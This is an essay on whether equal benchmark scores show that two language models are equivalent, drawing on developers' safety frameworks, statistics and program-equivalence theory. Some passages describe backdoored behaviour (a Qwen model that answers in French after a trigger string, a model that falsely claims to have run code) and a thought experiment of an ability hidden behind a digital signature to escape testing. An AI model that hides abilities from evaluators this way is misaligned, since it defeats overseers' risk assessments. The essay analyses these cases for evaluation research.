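# Equivalence of language models on tests, and the capabilities that tests do not show

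## What it means to call two language models equivalent

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these programs on very large collections of writing, release them to the public and replace them with newer versions, often within months. They test each model before release. Some tests measure how useful the model is, and others measure whether it could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer network. If a new version gets the same results as the old one, its developer may call the two equivalent and apply to the new model whatever people had concluded about the old one.

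Model A, the reference model, has gone through a full assessment, and the public already uses it. The developer trains A somewhat further to produce a new version, model B, and wants to release it. B scores the same as A on every test the developer runs. People know a fair amount about A. How much of that do they also know about B?

### Who makes the claim, and why

Developers make such claims mainly because thorough testing is slow and releases are frequent. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, OpenAI said it could now release better models more often than ever. It therefore wanted automated tests that keep up, and occasional deeper investigations to check those tests. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, treats 20 business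 days or more as a suitable evaluation period for most risks and methods, but a model "similarly safe or safer" than one already cleared can skip some of the checks.

OpenAI's rules for derived models are similar. Suppose the company has judged that a model falls below its "High" danger threshold, and then distils it (trains another model to imitate it), fine-tunes it, or quantizes it (stores its numbers at lower precision). The resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. The rule therefore depends heavily on OpenAI noticing such a rise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the release of an updated model as one possible occasion for "lighter-touch" evaluations, so the company may well rely on a quick set of tests to notice it. These provisions may not last, as Constantin (2026) reported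 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun to rework the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic used to have a numerical version of the rule. When it released Claude Opus 4.1, its policy required comprehensive safety evaluations only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them, according to the *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card*. *Opus 4.1 is an incremental improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the two conditions, either of which was enough. One was a gain on automated tests in risky domains equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms). The other was six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Opus 4.1 met neither, so the full round of tests was optional. The six-month condition allows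 for an assessment going out of date even if the model hasn't changed, because people get better at using it.

Anthropic has since rewritten that policy, but it still relies a good deal on comparison with earlier models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company wrote that it may leave out laborious investigations for a model that does not push the capability frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Its example was the uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance at some task. It judged Opus 5 "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. A few weeks earlier, it had written in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that this model did not advance its capability frontier either.

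Strictly, these are one-sided claims that B can do no more than A. Equivalence also requires that B can do no less. The one-sided claim is usually enough for judging danger, but it has the same difficulty, because it covers everything B can do, including what nobody has tried.

### How a model produces text, and how a test scores it

A language model works one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds the token to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a reply whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 comes up about 36 times in 100. Because the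 drawing is random, the same prompt can produce different replies. A tester can make the software take the most likely token every time, but then sees only one of the many replies the model could give.

A model's full response to a prompt is its output distribution, which gives a probability to each possible reply. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' output distributions. One of its measures is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of replies. If model A writes working code for a certain prompt 70% of the time and model B does so 60% of the time, their total variation distance on that prompt is at least 0.1. If the distance is zero, the two models have the same output distribution for that prompt.

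An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of tests, called items. Each item has a prompt and a rule for grading the reply, such as comparing the chosen option with an answer key or running the model's code to see whether it works. The tester samples one or more replies per item, grades them, and averages the grades to get the score. Because sampling is random, the score varies between runs. Suppose a model answers each of 100 items once, with probability 0.7 of getting each one right. Its expected score is 70 and the standard deviation is about 4.6 points, so two runs of the same model will differ by five or more points about half the time. People therefore call two scores equal when they differ by less than an amount they have agreed to ignore, called the equivalence margin.

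### Prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning

A model's score also depends on how much effort the tester puts in, and working on the prompt takes the least effort. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted that a tester can give a model the same task through many different prompts, and that small changes in wording can change its behaviour in important ways. The paper added that there was no general method for determining in advance whether a model has a given capability.

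A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. A bare model asked to fix a faulty program has one chance to write a corrected version. Inside a scaffold, the same model can run the program, receive the error message as text, and try again twenty times.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself. The tester trains it on a modest set of examples, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its probabilities. This can teach the model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones, so an ability that appears after fine-tuning may not have been there before. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers one way to tell the difference, which is to update very few parameters. Chowdhury and colleagues had already found prompts that led Qwen, a family of models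 from Alibaba, to claim that it had run code when it had not. Their search found no prompts that made it lash out at the user in anger or recommend hard drugs. The fine-tuning experiment then trained Qwen towards each of the three behaviours while updating only 5% of the parameters of a small add-on to the network. On the paper's scale of how much of a behaviour this recovers, the false claims about code reached 0.64, and the other two stayed at 0.00. The experiment covered only one model and three behaviours, none of them a skill, but it suggests that training so few parameters mostly brings out what is already there.

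All this work is commonly called elicitation. In both of its frameworks, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving.

### Can do, tends to do, does when asked

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, such as a given scaffold and number of attempts. Propensity is what it tends to do. The European Commission chapter lists the two separately, with offensive cyber skills and long-horizon planning among the capabilities, and discriminatory bias and a tendency to "hallucinate" among the propensities. Default behaviour is narrower, covering only how a model responds to a plain request made without special effort.

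A model's default behaviour can be a poor guide to its capability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a single model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who tested both on those tasks could easily record very different scores and wrongly conclude that Fable 5.1 was a much weaker model.

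A developer can test two versions of a model to distinguish what it is unable to do from what it refuses to do. Anthropic did this when it checked whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, fell well short of the capability needed. The fully trained version refused the tasks, and those refusals alone would not have shown whether the model could do them.

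### Four strengths of claim

Someone who calls B equivalent to A could mean any of four things. Each includes the ones above it and adds something.

1. Equal scores: A and B get the same averages on the evaluation suite, within the margin.
2. Equal answers: on every prompt in the suite, A and B have the same output distribution.
3. Equal behaviour: they have the same output distribution on every prompt that anyone could send, tested or not.
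4. Equal abilities: in addition, they reach the same performance on every task under any elicitation, including fine-tuning.

Two models can get the same score on a test while answering many of its questions differently. For example, on a test with 50 chemistry questions and 50 law questions, model A might get all of the chemistry and 30 of the law questions right, while model B gets 30 of the chemistry and all of the law questions right. Both score 80, but on 40 questions one model is right and the other is wrong. Even developers do not always treat models with matching scores as equally capable. On automated evaluations for chemical and biological risk, Opus 5 performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in that domain.

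Two models that give the same answers on a test suite can still behave differently on other prompts. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a Qwen model fine-tuned on 500 examples. In 150 of them, a rare string of characters preceded the prompt and the reply was in French; the other 350 were ordinary English examples. The resulting model, which we can call B, replies entirely in French when the string appears. Let A be the same Qwen model fine-tuned on only the ordinary examples, and suppose that A and B give the same answers on a suite that does not contain the string. This is an idealisation, because real fine-tuning would also shift B's ordinary replies a little. The suite will not bring out the French, and nobody who didn't know about the string would think to include it.

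Models can also differ outside the tested prompts without anyone planting the difference. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) compares several of OpenAI's InstructGPT models with the older GPT-2 by looking at which small changes to the input leave a model's response unchanged. Two of the InstructGPT models seemed equivalent on ordinary test performance, but the changes that left the response unchanged in one of them, text-davinci-001, were more similar to those for GPT-2.

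Equal behaviour also doesn't imply equal abilities, though for a narrower reason. A scaffold only sends text to a model and reads text back, so if two models have the same output distribution on every prompt, no wording, tool or number of attempts can distinguish them. They can still differ under elicitation that uses or changes the model's internals, especially fine-tuning. Suppose B is A plus an extra block of parameters that holds some skill, and B multiplies the block's output by a single number, currently zero. A and B then behave identically on every prompt. But if both are fine-tuned on a few examples of the skill, the training only has to move that number away from zero in B, while A has to learn the skill from scratch.

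Nobody builds models that way on purpose, but ordinary training can produce something similar. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a first round of fine-tuning on Qwen3.5-9B left its results on two general tests, one of mathematics and one of broad knowledge, largely unchanged. Further fine-tuning on one particular behaviour then made a different, untargeted behaviour emerge. Fine-tuning on similar but distinct behaviours did not have the same effect. This evidence concerns a tendency rather than a skill, and two general tests cover only a small part of all possible prompts, so the result is analogous to the thought experiment but does not prove that such pairs exist in practice.

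"Any elicitation" also needs a limit, because enough training can teach almost any model almost anything, and the difference between A and B would disappear. A usable claim of equal abilities has to specify how much effort goes into elicitation and what skills and tools the people doing it have.

### The question

A developer about to release model B usually has evidence for equal scores, and could gather evidence for equal answers by taking many more samples per prompt. People affected by B also care about equal behaviour, which includes what it does on prompts that nobody tried, and equal abilities, which include what a determined user can get it to do. Can evidence for equal scores and equal answers ever justify either of these claims?

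Equivalence on the tested prompts does not logically imply equivalence on all prompts, as the examples above show. People often justifiably infer from a sample to a whole population, but the inference needs an extra premise. One candidate is that the tested prompts are representative of the untested ones, which is a coverage argument. Another is that testers tried so hard to elicit abilities from both models that any still hidden would take more effort to find than a realistic user could make. A third approach compares the models' output distributions statistically instead of their scores, over as many prompts as is practical.

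Knowing how two models were trained could also help establish that they are equivalent. A theorem in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* bounds the difference between two models by the gap between the distributions that their training aimed at, plus a learning error for each model. Two models that have each learned their target almost perfectly can still differ if their targets differ. The guarantee also gets weaker the more often a prompt appears in use relative to training, so a trigger string that is rare in training but that an attacker uses often is about the worst case.

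## Equal scores and equal answers

Models A and B can get the same score while getting different items right, as in the earlier example of the chemistry and law questions. A user who switches from A to B will notice if B fails the items that matter to them.

### How much two models with the same score can disagree

Two models with the same score can differ in which questions they answer correctly. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If they get the same 70 right, there is no question that only one of them gets right. If they never get the same question wrong, A alone fails on 30 questions and B alone fails on another 30, so exactly one of them is right on 60. If their errors are independent, so that A's failure on a question does not change B's chances, then on average A alone is right on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of questions and B alone on another 21%, or 42% in total.

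*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used real models' existing answers to two tests to measure how often each pair of models chose different answers. The tests were MMLU-Pro (12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry). Models of comparable accuracy differed on 16–66% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–65% of the GPQA questions. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, the ranges were 16–38% and 17–32%.

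These figures slightly overstate the kind of disagreement in the example above, because they include questions that both models got wrong in different ways. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in accuracy among the models above 60%, since a model that scores 62% must differ from one that scores 78% on at least 16% of questions. But even 38% is below the 42% we would expect if two models each scored 70% and made errors independently, so strong models probably tend to fail on the same questions, though not always.

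Some disagreement is noise. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs of it will disagree on 42% of the questions on average, as would two different models with the same accuracy and independent errors. Yang and Wang avoided most of this noise by using answers for which the software always took the most likely token, but some remains because the software that runs a model is slightly unpredictable. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, repeated such runs with identical wording and found that between 0.2% and 4.9% of answers changed from right to wrong or back. They used other models and tests, but Yang and Wang's 16% is far enough above 4.9% that noise is unlikely to explain it.

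Which questions a model gets wrong can matter more than how many it gets wrong. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which AI annotators read 10,000 patient records and mark whether each mentions a side effect. Two annotators were 93.6% and 93.8% accurate, but the first tended to miss side effects in patients on the new drug and the second in patients on the comparison drug. The drug's true effect, as a regression coefficient, was 1.0. Their annotations gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, so the first made the drug look much safer than it was and the second made it look more dangerous. An annotator that was only 85% accurate but made random errors gave a closer estimate than either, at 0.62.

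They then had eight language models re-grade children's essays from a real trial of a reading programme. The programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, against 0.44 with human graders. When eight models classified Russian television news, two reversed the sign of the original finding. The eight models varied a lot in size and presumably in ability, so the simulation is better evidence about models with equal scores.

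### Rewording the questions

A test normally asks each question in one wording, so two models can also tie because the wording happens to suit them both. Faghih and colleagues defined the *accessibility* of a question as the probability that a model answers it correctly when someone rewords it without changing its meaning. A model's accessibility profile is the set of these probabilities across a whole test. To estimate them, the researchers had one model reword the questions and used other models to discard any rewordings that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with these decisions on 97–98% of the 1,072 pairs they checked. Each question had at least five wordings, and every model answered all of them.

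Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how consistently they answer each question. Suppose A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly however they are worded, and always fails on the other 30. B has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, independently for each wording. Both average 70%. If we ask each question in five wordings, A gets at least one right on 70 questions, and all five right on the same 70. B gets at least one right on nearly all 100 (1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8%), but all five right on only about 17 (0.7⁵ = 16.8%). B is better for a programmer who can check each attempt and retry, and A is better for a clinic that acts on the first answer it gets.

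Faghih and colleagues found milder versions of this across six tests and more than twenty models. Of the 164 pairs of models they identified with accuracies within 3 points of each other, 87% differed more in the share of questions they got right under every wording than in accuracy. In 24% of the pairs, the more accurate model had the smaller share.

They also compared 118 pairs with nearly equal average accessibility. In 53% of them, one model was ahead when one success in five wordings was enough, and the other was ahead when all five had to succeed. Matching the averages makes such reversals more likely. With two wordings, the chance of at least one success and the chance of two successes always add up to twice the average, so if two models have the same average, the one that is ahead on one measure must be behind on the other. The size of the gaps is more informative, and both gaps exceeded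 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs.

The largest gap was between Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and its direct successor, LLaMA-3.1 8B, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their average accessibility differed by less than 0.1 points. The older model was 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings had to produce a correct answer, and 9.3 points behind when one was enough. A developer comparing only the averages would have called the two versions equivalent. Some of the newer model's gains were answers that appear only under certain wordings, which might also count as latent capability.

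### A tie between two leading models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines ten evaluations into a single Intelligence Index. In its table of 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 points. Two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that they had also tied at 62 on its index for coding agents. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra had used about a third as many output tokens per task as Fable 5.1.

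The models' scores are less even on the individual tests in the table below. The last row covers an exam of very hard expert questions. Its scores come from a table that OpenAI published with the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces that table.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 53 | 53 |
| Coding Agent Index | 62 | 62 |
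| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 59.1% | 52.0% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows completed in full) | 41.6% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |

Terminal-Bench has only 66 tasks, so a gap of 7 points could be due to chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 9.5 points on AutomationBench, which has 657 tasks.

The tie also depended on which tests went into the average. OpenAI's launch table used version 4.1.1 of the same index, on which Fable 5.1 led by 65.7 to 61.2. Artificial Analysis then changed several of the tests, and the lead disappeared. The order on Humanity's Last Exam also changed in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 64% and Fable 5.1 scored 60%.

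More recent ties have been just as fragile. In late November, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at maximum effort, but that at a lower setting the top models all tied at 62.

### Why finding no difference is not finding equivalence

A tester will often compare two models' scores with a significance test, which assumes that the models are equally good and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the tester may wrongly conclude that the models are equal when there was too little data to tell.

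With 100 items and scores near 70%, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so the test detects only gaps of roughly 13 points or more. If B's true score were 62%, 8 points below A's, the test would miss the difference more than three times in four. A developer who wants to find no difference can make that result more likely by using fewer items.

Public rankings also treat models as tied on these grounds. Arena ranks models by users' blind votes. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese round-up of Arena's rankings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in mid-November with 1526 points, plus or minus 10. Gemini 4 Argon, an older model from the same family, had 1522, plus or minus 5. The round-up counted them as joint first because the gap was within the margin of error. But if those are independent 95% intervals, the newer model could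 be anywhere from about 7 points behind to 15 ahead, and 15 points was also the gap between first and third place.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming equivalence. The usual method is two one-sided tests. The tester fixes an equivalence margin, say 3 points, before seeing any results. The tester then tests the hypothesis that B is worse than A by at least 3 points and the hypothesis that B is better by at least 3 points. The tester may claim equivalence only after rejecting both, usually at the 5% level. This gives the same result as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −3 and +3.

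Suppose A and B both score exactly 70% on 1,000 items, with independent errors. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 2.05 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a margin of 1.645 standard errors, so a developer can claim only that the models differ by less than about 3.4 points. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 11,400 items, even with a perfect tie. Two equally good models will typically differ by a point or two on 1,000 items rather than tie, and a test of two such models would need about 36,000 items for an 80% chance of passing at a 1-point margin.

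The margin also depends on how often the models disagree. If both answer the same items and get the same score, the standard error of the difference is √(d/n), where n is the number of items and d is the share that only one model gets right. With 1,000 items, the margin is 2.3 points if d is 20%, 3.4 points if it is 42%, and 4.0 points if it is 60%. A developer who has each model's answers to every item can therefore claim a smaller margin when the models mostly agree.

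In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the 500 reasoning questions in the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis's published methodology for the test lists one run per question. If the errors were independent, this tie would support equivalence within about 4.3 points. On the other 500 questions, which test knowledge, Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

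A developer who only wants to show that B is no more capable than A, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules mostly require, can run just the statistical test that assumes B is better, with the same margin. Either way, the result describes average performance on questions like those in the benchmark. A margin of 3.4 points on 1,000 items is wide enough for B to have completely gained or lost an ability that only 30 of those items require.

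How large the margin should be depends on how much harm a difference of a given size could do, which is hard to work out from a test score. The statistics do not determine the margin.

### Drift over successive versions

If model A is equivalent to B within a margin, and B is equivalent to C, A and C may still differ by more than that margin. Suppose A scores 30% on a test of hacking skill, and its next five versions score 33%, 36%, 39%, 42% and 45%. With a margin of 3 points, the developer could call each new version equivalent to the one before it and keep relying on A's safety assessment, even though the fifth version scores 15 points higher than A.

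The simplest remedy is to compare every new version with A, the last model to go through the full assessment, as under Anthropic's earlier policy. The developer then has to keep A available and rerun it whenever the tests change, which happens often, as the Artificial Analysis index shows. Another remedy is to divide the 3-point margin among the five steps, which leaves 0.6 points for each. At scores near 30% or 70%, two models with identical scores would then need a test of about 31,600 items to pass as equivalent, compared with about 1,300 for a 3-point margin.

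A model's answers can change while its score stays about the same. Faghih and colleagues compared models before and after 119 changes, such as moving to a larger model or turning on a reasoning mode. In 19 of these, accuracy changed by at most one point, but accessibility changed on a median of 18% of questions, and on 74% in one case. Part of this is noise, because rerunning the same model changed the measured accessibility of 5.5–11.6% of questions on a mathematics test.

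Even among the 83 changes that raised accuracy, losses in accessibility typically cancelled about a third of the gains. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher on the Intelligence Index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did worse on a benchmark of professional tasks and fell from 72% to 68% on the coding test DeepSWE. To notice losses like these, a developer has to keep A's result on every item, preferably from several runs, and check which items B no longer gets right.

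## Equivalence relative to a set of tests in computer science

Computer scientists had to decide when two programs count as the same long before language models existed. A programmer who replaces slow code with faster code needs to know that the new code does the same job. Computer scientists usually specify what a tester may do and call two programs equivalent if that tester cannot tell them apart. Two programs may therefore be equivalent for one tester and different for a more powerful one.

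### Inputs, functions and surrounding programs

The simplest tester has a fixed list of inputs. Suppose two programs each take a whole number n. One calculates n² + n + 41 and reports whether the result is prime, while the other prints "prime" every time. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so the programs agree on those forty inputs. At n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so they disagree. The programs are equivalent relative to the forty tests, but those tests don't show whether they agree on other inputs.

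If the tests include every possible input, two programs are equivalent only if they compute the same function. This is normally enough for programs that take an input and print a result. De Nicola and Hennessy (1984) observed in *Testing Equivalences for Processes* that, apart from efficiency, only the input-output behaviour of such a program matters. A fast sorting program and a slow one are equivalent in this sense.

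Programmers also swap pieces of programs, and these pieces do not always have their own inputs and outputs. James Morris defined equivalence for such pieces in his 1968 doctoral thesis at MIT. Two pieces are contextually equivalent if no surrounding program, called a context, gives a different result when one piece replaces the other. *The λ Insight Formally and the Science of Syntax* rates this definition as the thesis's most important and lasting contribution. *Equivalence in functional languages with effects* states a later version as a one-way comparison. One piece approximates another if, in every context that completes the program, either the program gives no result with the first piece, or it gives results with both pieces that a basic equality check cannot tell apart. Two pieces are equivalent when each approximates the other.

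Whether two pieces of code are equivalent depends on the contexts that the programming language allows. Suppose one piece calls a function f twice and adds the results, and another calls f once and doubles the result. If functions can only compute a result from their inputs, the two pieces are equivalent. If functions can also keep information between calls, a context can supply an f that counts its calls and returns the count. The first piece then gives 3 and the second gives 2, so they are not equivalent.

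### Machines that make hidden choices

Input-output functions are too crude to describe programs that interact with users while running, especially if they also make random or unpredictable choices. Suppose a drinks machine P accepts a coin, after which its tea and coffee buttons both work. Machine Q looks identical, but when the coin drops, a hidden mechanism connects only one of the buttons, sometimes tea and sometimes coffee.

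A tester who only collects records of completed steps cannot tell P from Q, because over many runs both machines produce the same records, "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee". But a customer who wants tea will soon notice the difference, because P always serves it and Q sometimes does nothing.

De Nicola and Hennessy made this difference precise. In their framework an observer interacts with a process, and each possible run succeeds or fails. Runs that get stuck or go on forever count as failures. A process *may* satisfy an observer if at least one run succeeds, and *must* satisfy it if every run does. Two processes are equivalent relative to a set of observers if they may satisfy the same observers in the set and must satisfy the same ones. If an observer inserts a coin, presses the tea button and waits for tea, P and Q both may satisfy it, but only P must.

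According to *Process Behaviour* (2010), equivalence under "may" corresponds to comparing traces, which are the sequences of steps a process can perform. Equivalence under "must" corresponds to comparing failures, which also record what a process can refuse to do after each sequence. The paper also describes using properties instead of tests, so that two processes are equivalent if they have the same properties. The difficulty of choosing tests then becomes one of choosing properties.

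Two components that pass the same tests separately cannot always replace each other inside a larger system. An example from De Nicola and Hennessy can be illustrated with a drinks machine. One component serves tea on request, and another makes a silent internal step and then serves tea on request. No observer in their framework can tell the two apart. If a machine offers a choice between coffee and what the component does, a customer can always get coffee when the machine uses the first component, but the second component's silent step may commit the machine to tea before the customer chooses. De Nicola and Hennessy therefore also defined a stricter relation, which holds only if the two components remain related in every context.

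Bisimulation is a finer notion of equivalence that also compares the machines' internal states. Two machines are bisimilar if we can pair up their states so that the starting states are paired and, whenever either machine can take a step from a paired state, the other can take the same step and the resulting states are also paired. For example, suppose two drink machines each have a single button. Machine R selects tea or coffee at random when the coin drops, and S does so when the customer presses the button. Every paying customer who presses the button gets one drink or the other, so R and S pass the same tests in both the "may" and the "must" sense. But they are not bisimilar, because after the coin drops S can still serve either drink, while R has already selected one. A tester could show the difference by copying each machine just after the coin drops and pressing the button on every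 copy. All copies of an R machine would serve the same drink, while copies of an S machine would vary.

Rob van Glabbeek ordered notions of equivalence like these by how finely they distinguish processes, from traces at the coarse end to bisimulation at the fine end. *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I* covers a broad class of sequential processes, for which fifteen of the notions differ, and uses imagined experiments in which someone pushes buttons on a machine to justify several of them. The ordering is partial because, for some pairs of notions, each distinguishes processes that the other treats as equivalent. All the notions in the ordering coincide for deterministic processes, in which each visible step leads to exactly one next state.

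### Moore's theorem

No finite amount of testing can identify a completely unknown machine, even a deterministic one. Edward Moore proved this in 1956 for sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine's current state and input determine its output and next state. For any finite experiment on such a machine, there is another machine that would have given exactly the same results, but some other experiment can tell the two apart.

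The proof constructs the other machine. If the original has 5 states and the tester gives it 1,000 inputs, we can build a copy that also counts its inputs. The copy gives the same outputs as the original for the first 1,000 inputs and different outputs after that. It needs at most 5 × 1,001 = 5,005 states, so it is still a finite machine. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help the tester, because both machines give the same outputs during the test, so the tester would make the same choices with either. One more input would reveal the difference, but we could then build another copy that counts to 1,001.

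A tester who rules out copies much larger than the original may still miss one that waits for a password, which can be much smaller than one that counts. If the machine has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, there are 1,024 different sequences of ten inputs. An experiment of 1,000 inputs contains at most 991 of them, so at least 33 never occur. A copy can use one of these as its password and change its behaviour after receiving it. The copy only has to track how much of the password has just arrived, which takes at most 55 states. The model that replied in French after a rare string of characters was a copy of this sort.

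If a tester knows in advance how many states the machine can have, a finite set of tests can settle the question. Moore's result concerns a tester who doesn't know this. It shows that the experiment alone cannot exclude a hidden difference, but not that one is likely. Any confidence that there is no such difference must come from something else the tester knows.

### Testers with limited computing power

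Cryptographers call two sources of data computationally indistinguishable if no feasible computation can tell them apart. More exactly, they consider two families of distributions, Xₙ and Yₙ, where n measures the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key. A distinguishing program D receives a sample from one of the two and prints 1 or 0. Its advantage is

|Pr[D prints 1 on a sample from Xₙ] − Pr[D prints 1 on a sample from Yₙ]|.

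The families are computationally indistinguishable if, for every D whose running time grows no faster than some power of n, the advantage eventually stays below 1/n, 1/n², and so on for every power.

Two distributions can meet this standard and still be almost as different as possible. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If it turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ strings, while fair coin flips can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The total variation distance between the generator's output and real coin flips is therefore at least 1 − 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁸⁷², and the maximum is 1. A tester with unlimited time could tell them apart by trying every seed. At a billion billion seeds per second, this would take about eleven trillion years, and nobody knows a feasible shortcut for a well-designed generator.

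A model could hide an ability in the same way. Suppose B responds exactly as A does unless the prompt contains a valid digital signature, a string that only someone with a certain secret key can feasibly make. A tester without the key could send carefully chosen prompts for years and never trigger the difference, while anyone with the key could demonstrate it in one attempt. A short program can distinguish A from B by sending a signed prompt, but the tester has no practical way to find that program.

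Signatures are an extreme case, and testers can overlook differences that involve no cryptography. But the example shows that whether a hard search finds a difference depends on the searcher as well as the models. Searchers are limited by more than computing power. A grader who can't tell a good answer from a subtly wrong one will miss differences that are visible in the models' answers.

### Rice's theorem

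Analysing the code of two programs does not fully overcome the limits of testing them from outside, because no algorithm can always correctly decide whether two programs are equivalent. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. Being equivalent to a given program is one of these properties.

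The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm solves it for all programs. Suppose we had a checker that could decide whether any program is equivalent to one that squares numbers. To find out whether some program *a* stops on input *i*, we could write a new program that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then squares the number it was given. The new program is equivalent to the squaring program exactly when *a* stops on *i*. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

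Rice's theorem rules out a single method that decides equivalence for all programs, but programmers can still prove particular pairs equivalent, and often do. The theorem also depends on programs that can run forever or accept inputs of any length. A language model has a fixed number of parameters and a maximum text length, and it computes each reply in a limited number of steps. Equivalence between two such models is therefore decidable, because there are finitely many possible prompts, and for each one we could in principle calculate the exact probability of every possible reply under A and under B.

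There are too many possible prompts to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, though most are gibberish that no user would send. A proof of equivalence would have to cover huge groups of prompts at once by reasoning about the parameters. That is trivial if A and B have identical parameters and run on the same software, and very hard otherwise.

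Rice's theorem can apply again when a model is placed in a scaffold. A model that can write programs, run them and store unlimited notes is part of a general-purpose computer, and questions about everything such a system might eventually do can be undecidable. But if A and B behave identically on every prompt, systems that use them in the same scaffold also behave identically, even if nobody can work out what those systems will do.

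### The same notions applied to language models

Most of these notions have a fairly direct counterpart for models A and B.

| Notion | What the tester may do | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on a test set | Run a fixed list of inputs | Same output distribution on every prompt in the evaluation suite |
| Same function | Run any input | Same output distribution on every possible prompt |
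| Contextual equivalence | Put the program inside any larger program | Same results in any scaffold, with any tools |
| Bisimulation | Copy the program partway through a run and continue each copy | Same probabilities for the next token after any partial text, including text hidden from the user |
| Computational indistinguishability | Any feasible computation | No difference that a realistic tester could find |

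In programming languages, the rules of the language fix which contexts exist, so a proof can cover them all. People keep inventing new scaffolds for language models, but every scaffold only exchanges text with the model, so equal behaviour on every prompt covers future scaffolds too. The one exception is timing. De Nicola and Hennessy noted that tests should be able to take time into account if the programming language does. If B writes the same replies as A but more slowly, a scaffold that stops after ten minutes can give B a lower score. A scaffold that sends a question to several models and uses the fastest reply could exclude B's replies altogether, much as the silent step removed coffee from the drinks machine.

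"May" and "must" are much less useful for language models. The usual way of sampling gives every token some probability above zero, unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, so nearly every model *may* pass nearly any test by luck, and almost no model *must* pass. Models differ in how likely they are to pass. Wang and Larsen extended the two notions to processes with random choices in 1992. Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues, in *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes*, took up two problems that this work had left open, including finding a complete set of algebraic rules for the resulting relations. If the theory was that hard for processes small enough to write out by hand, it is unlikely to yield a ready-made procedure for a network with billions of parameters.

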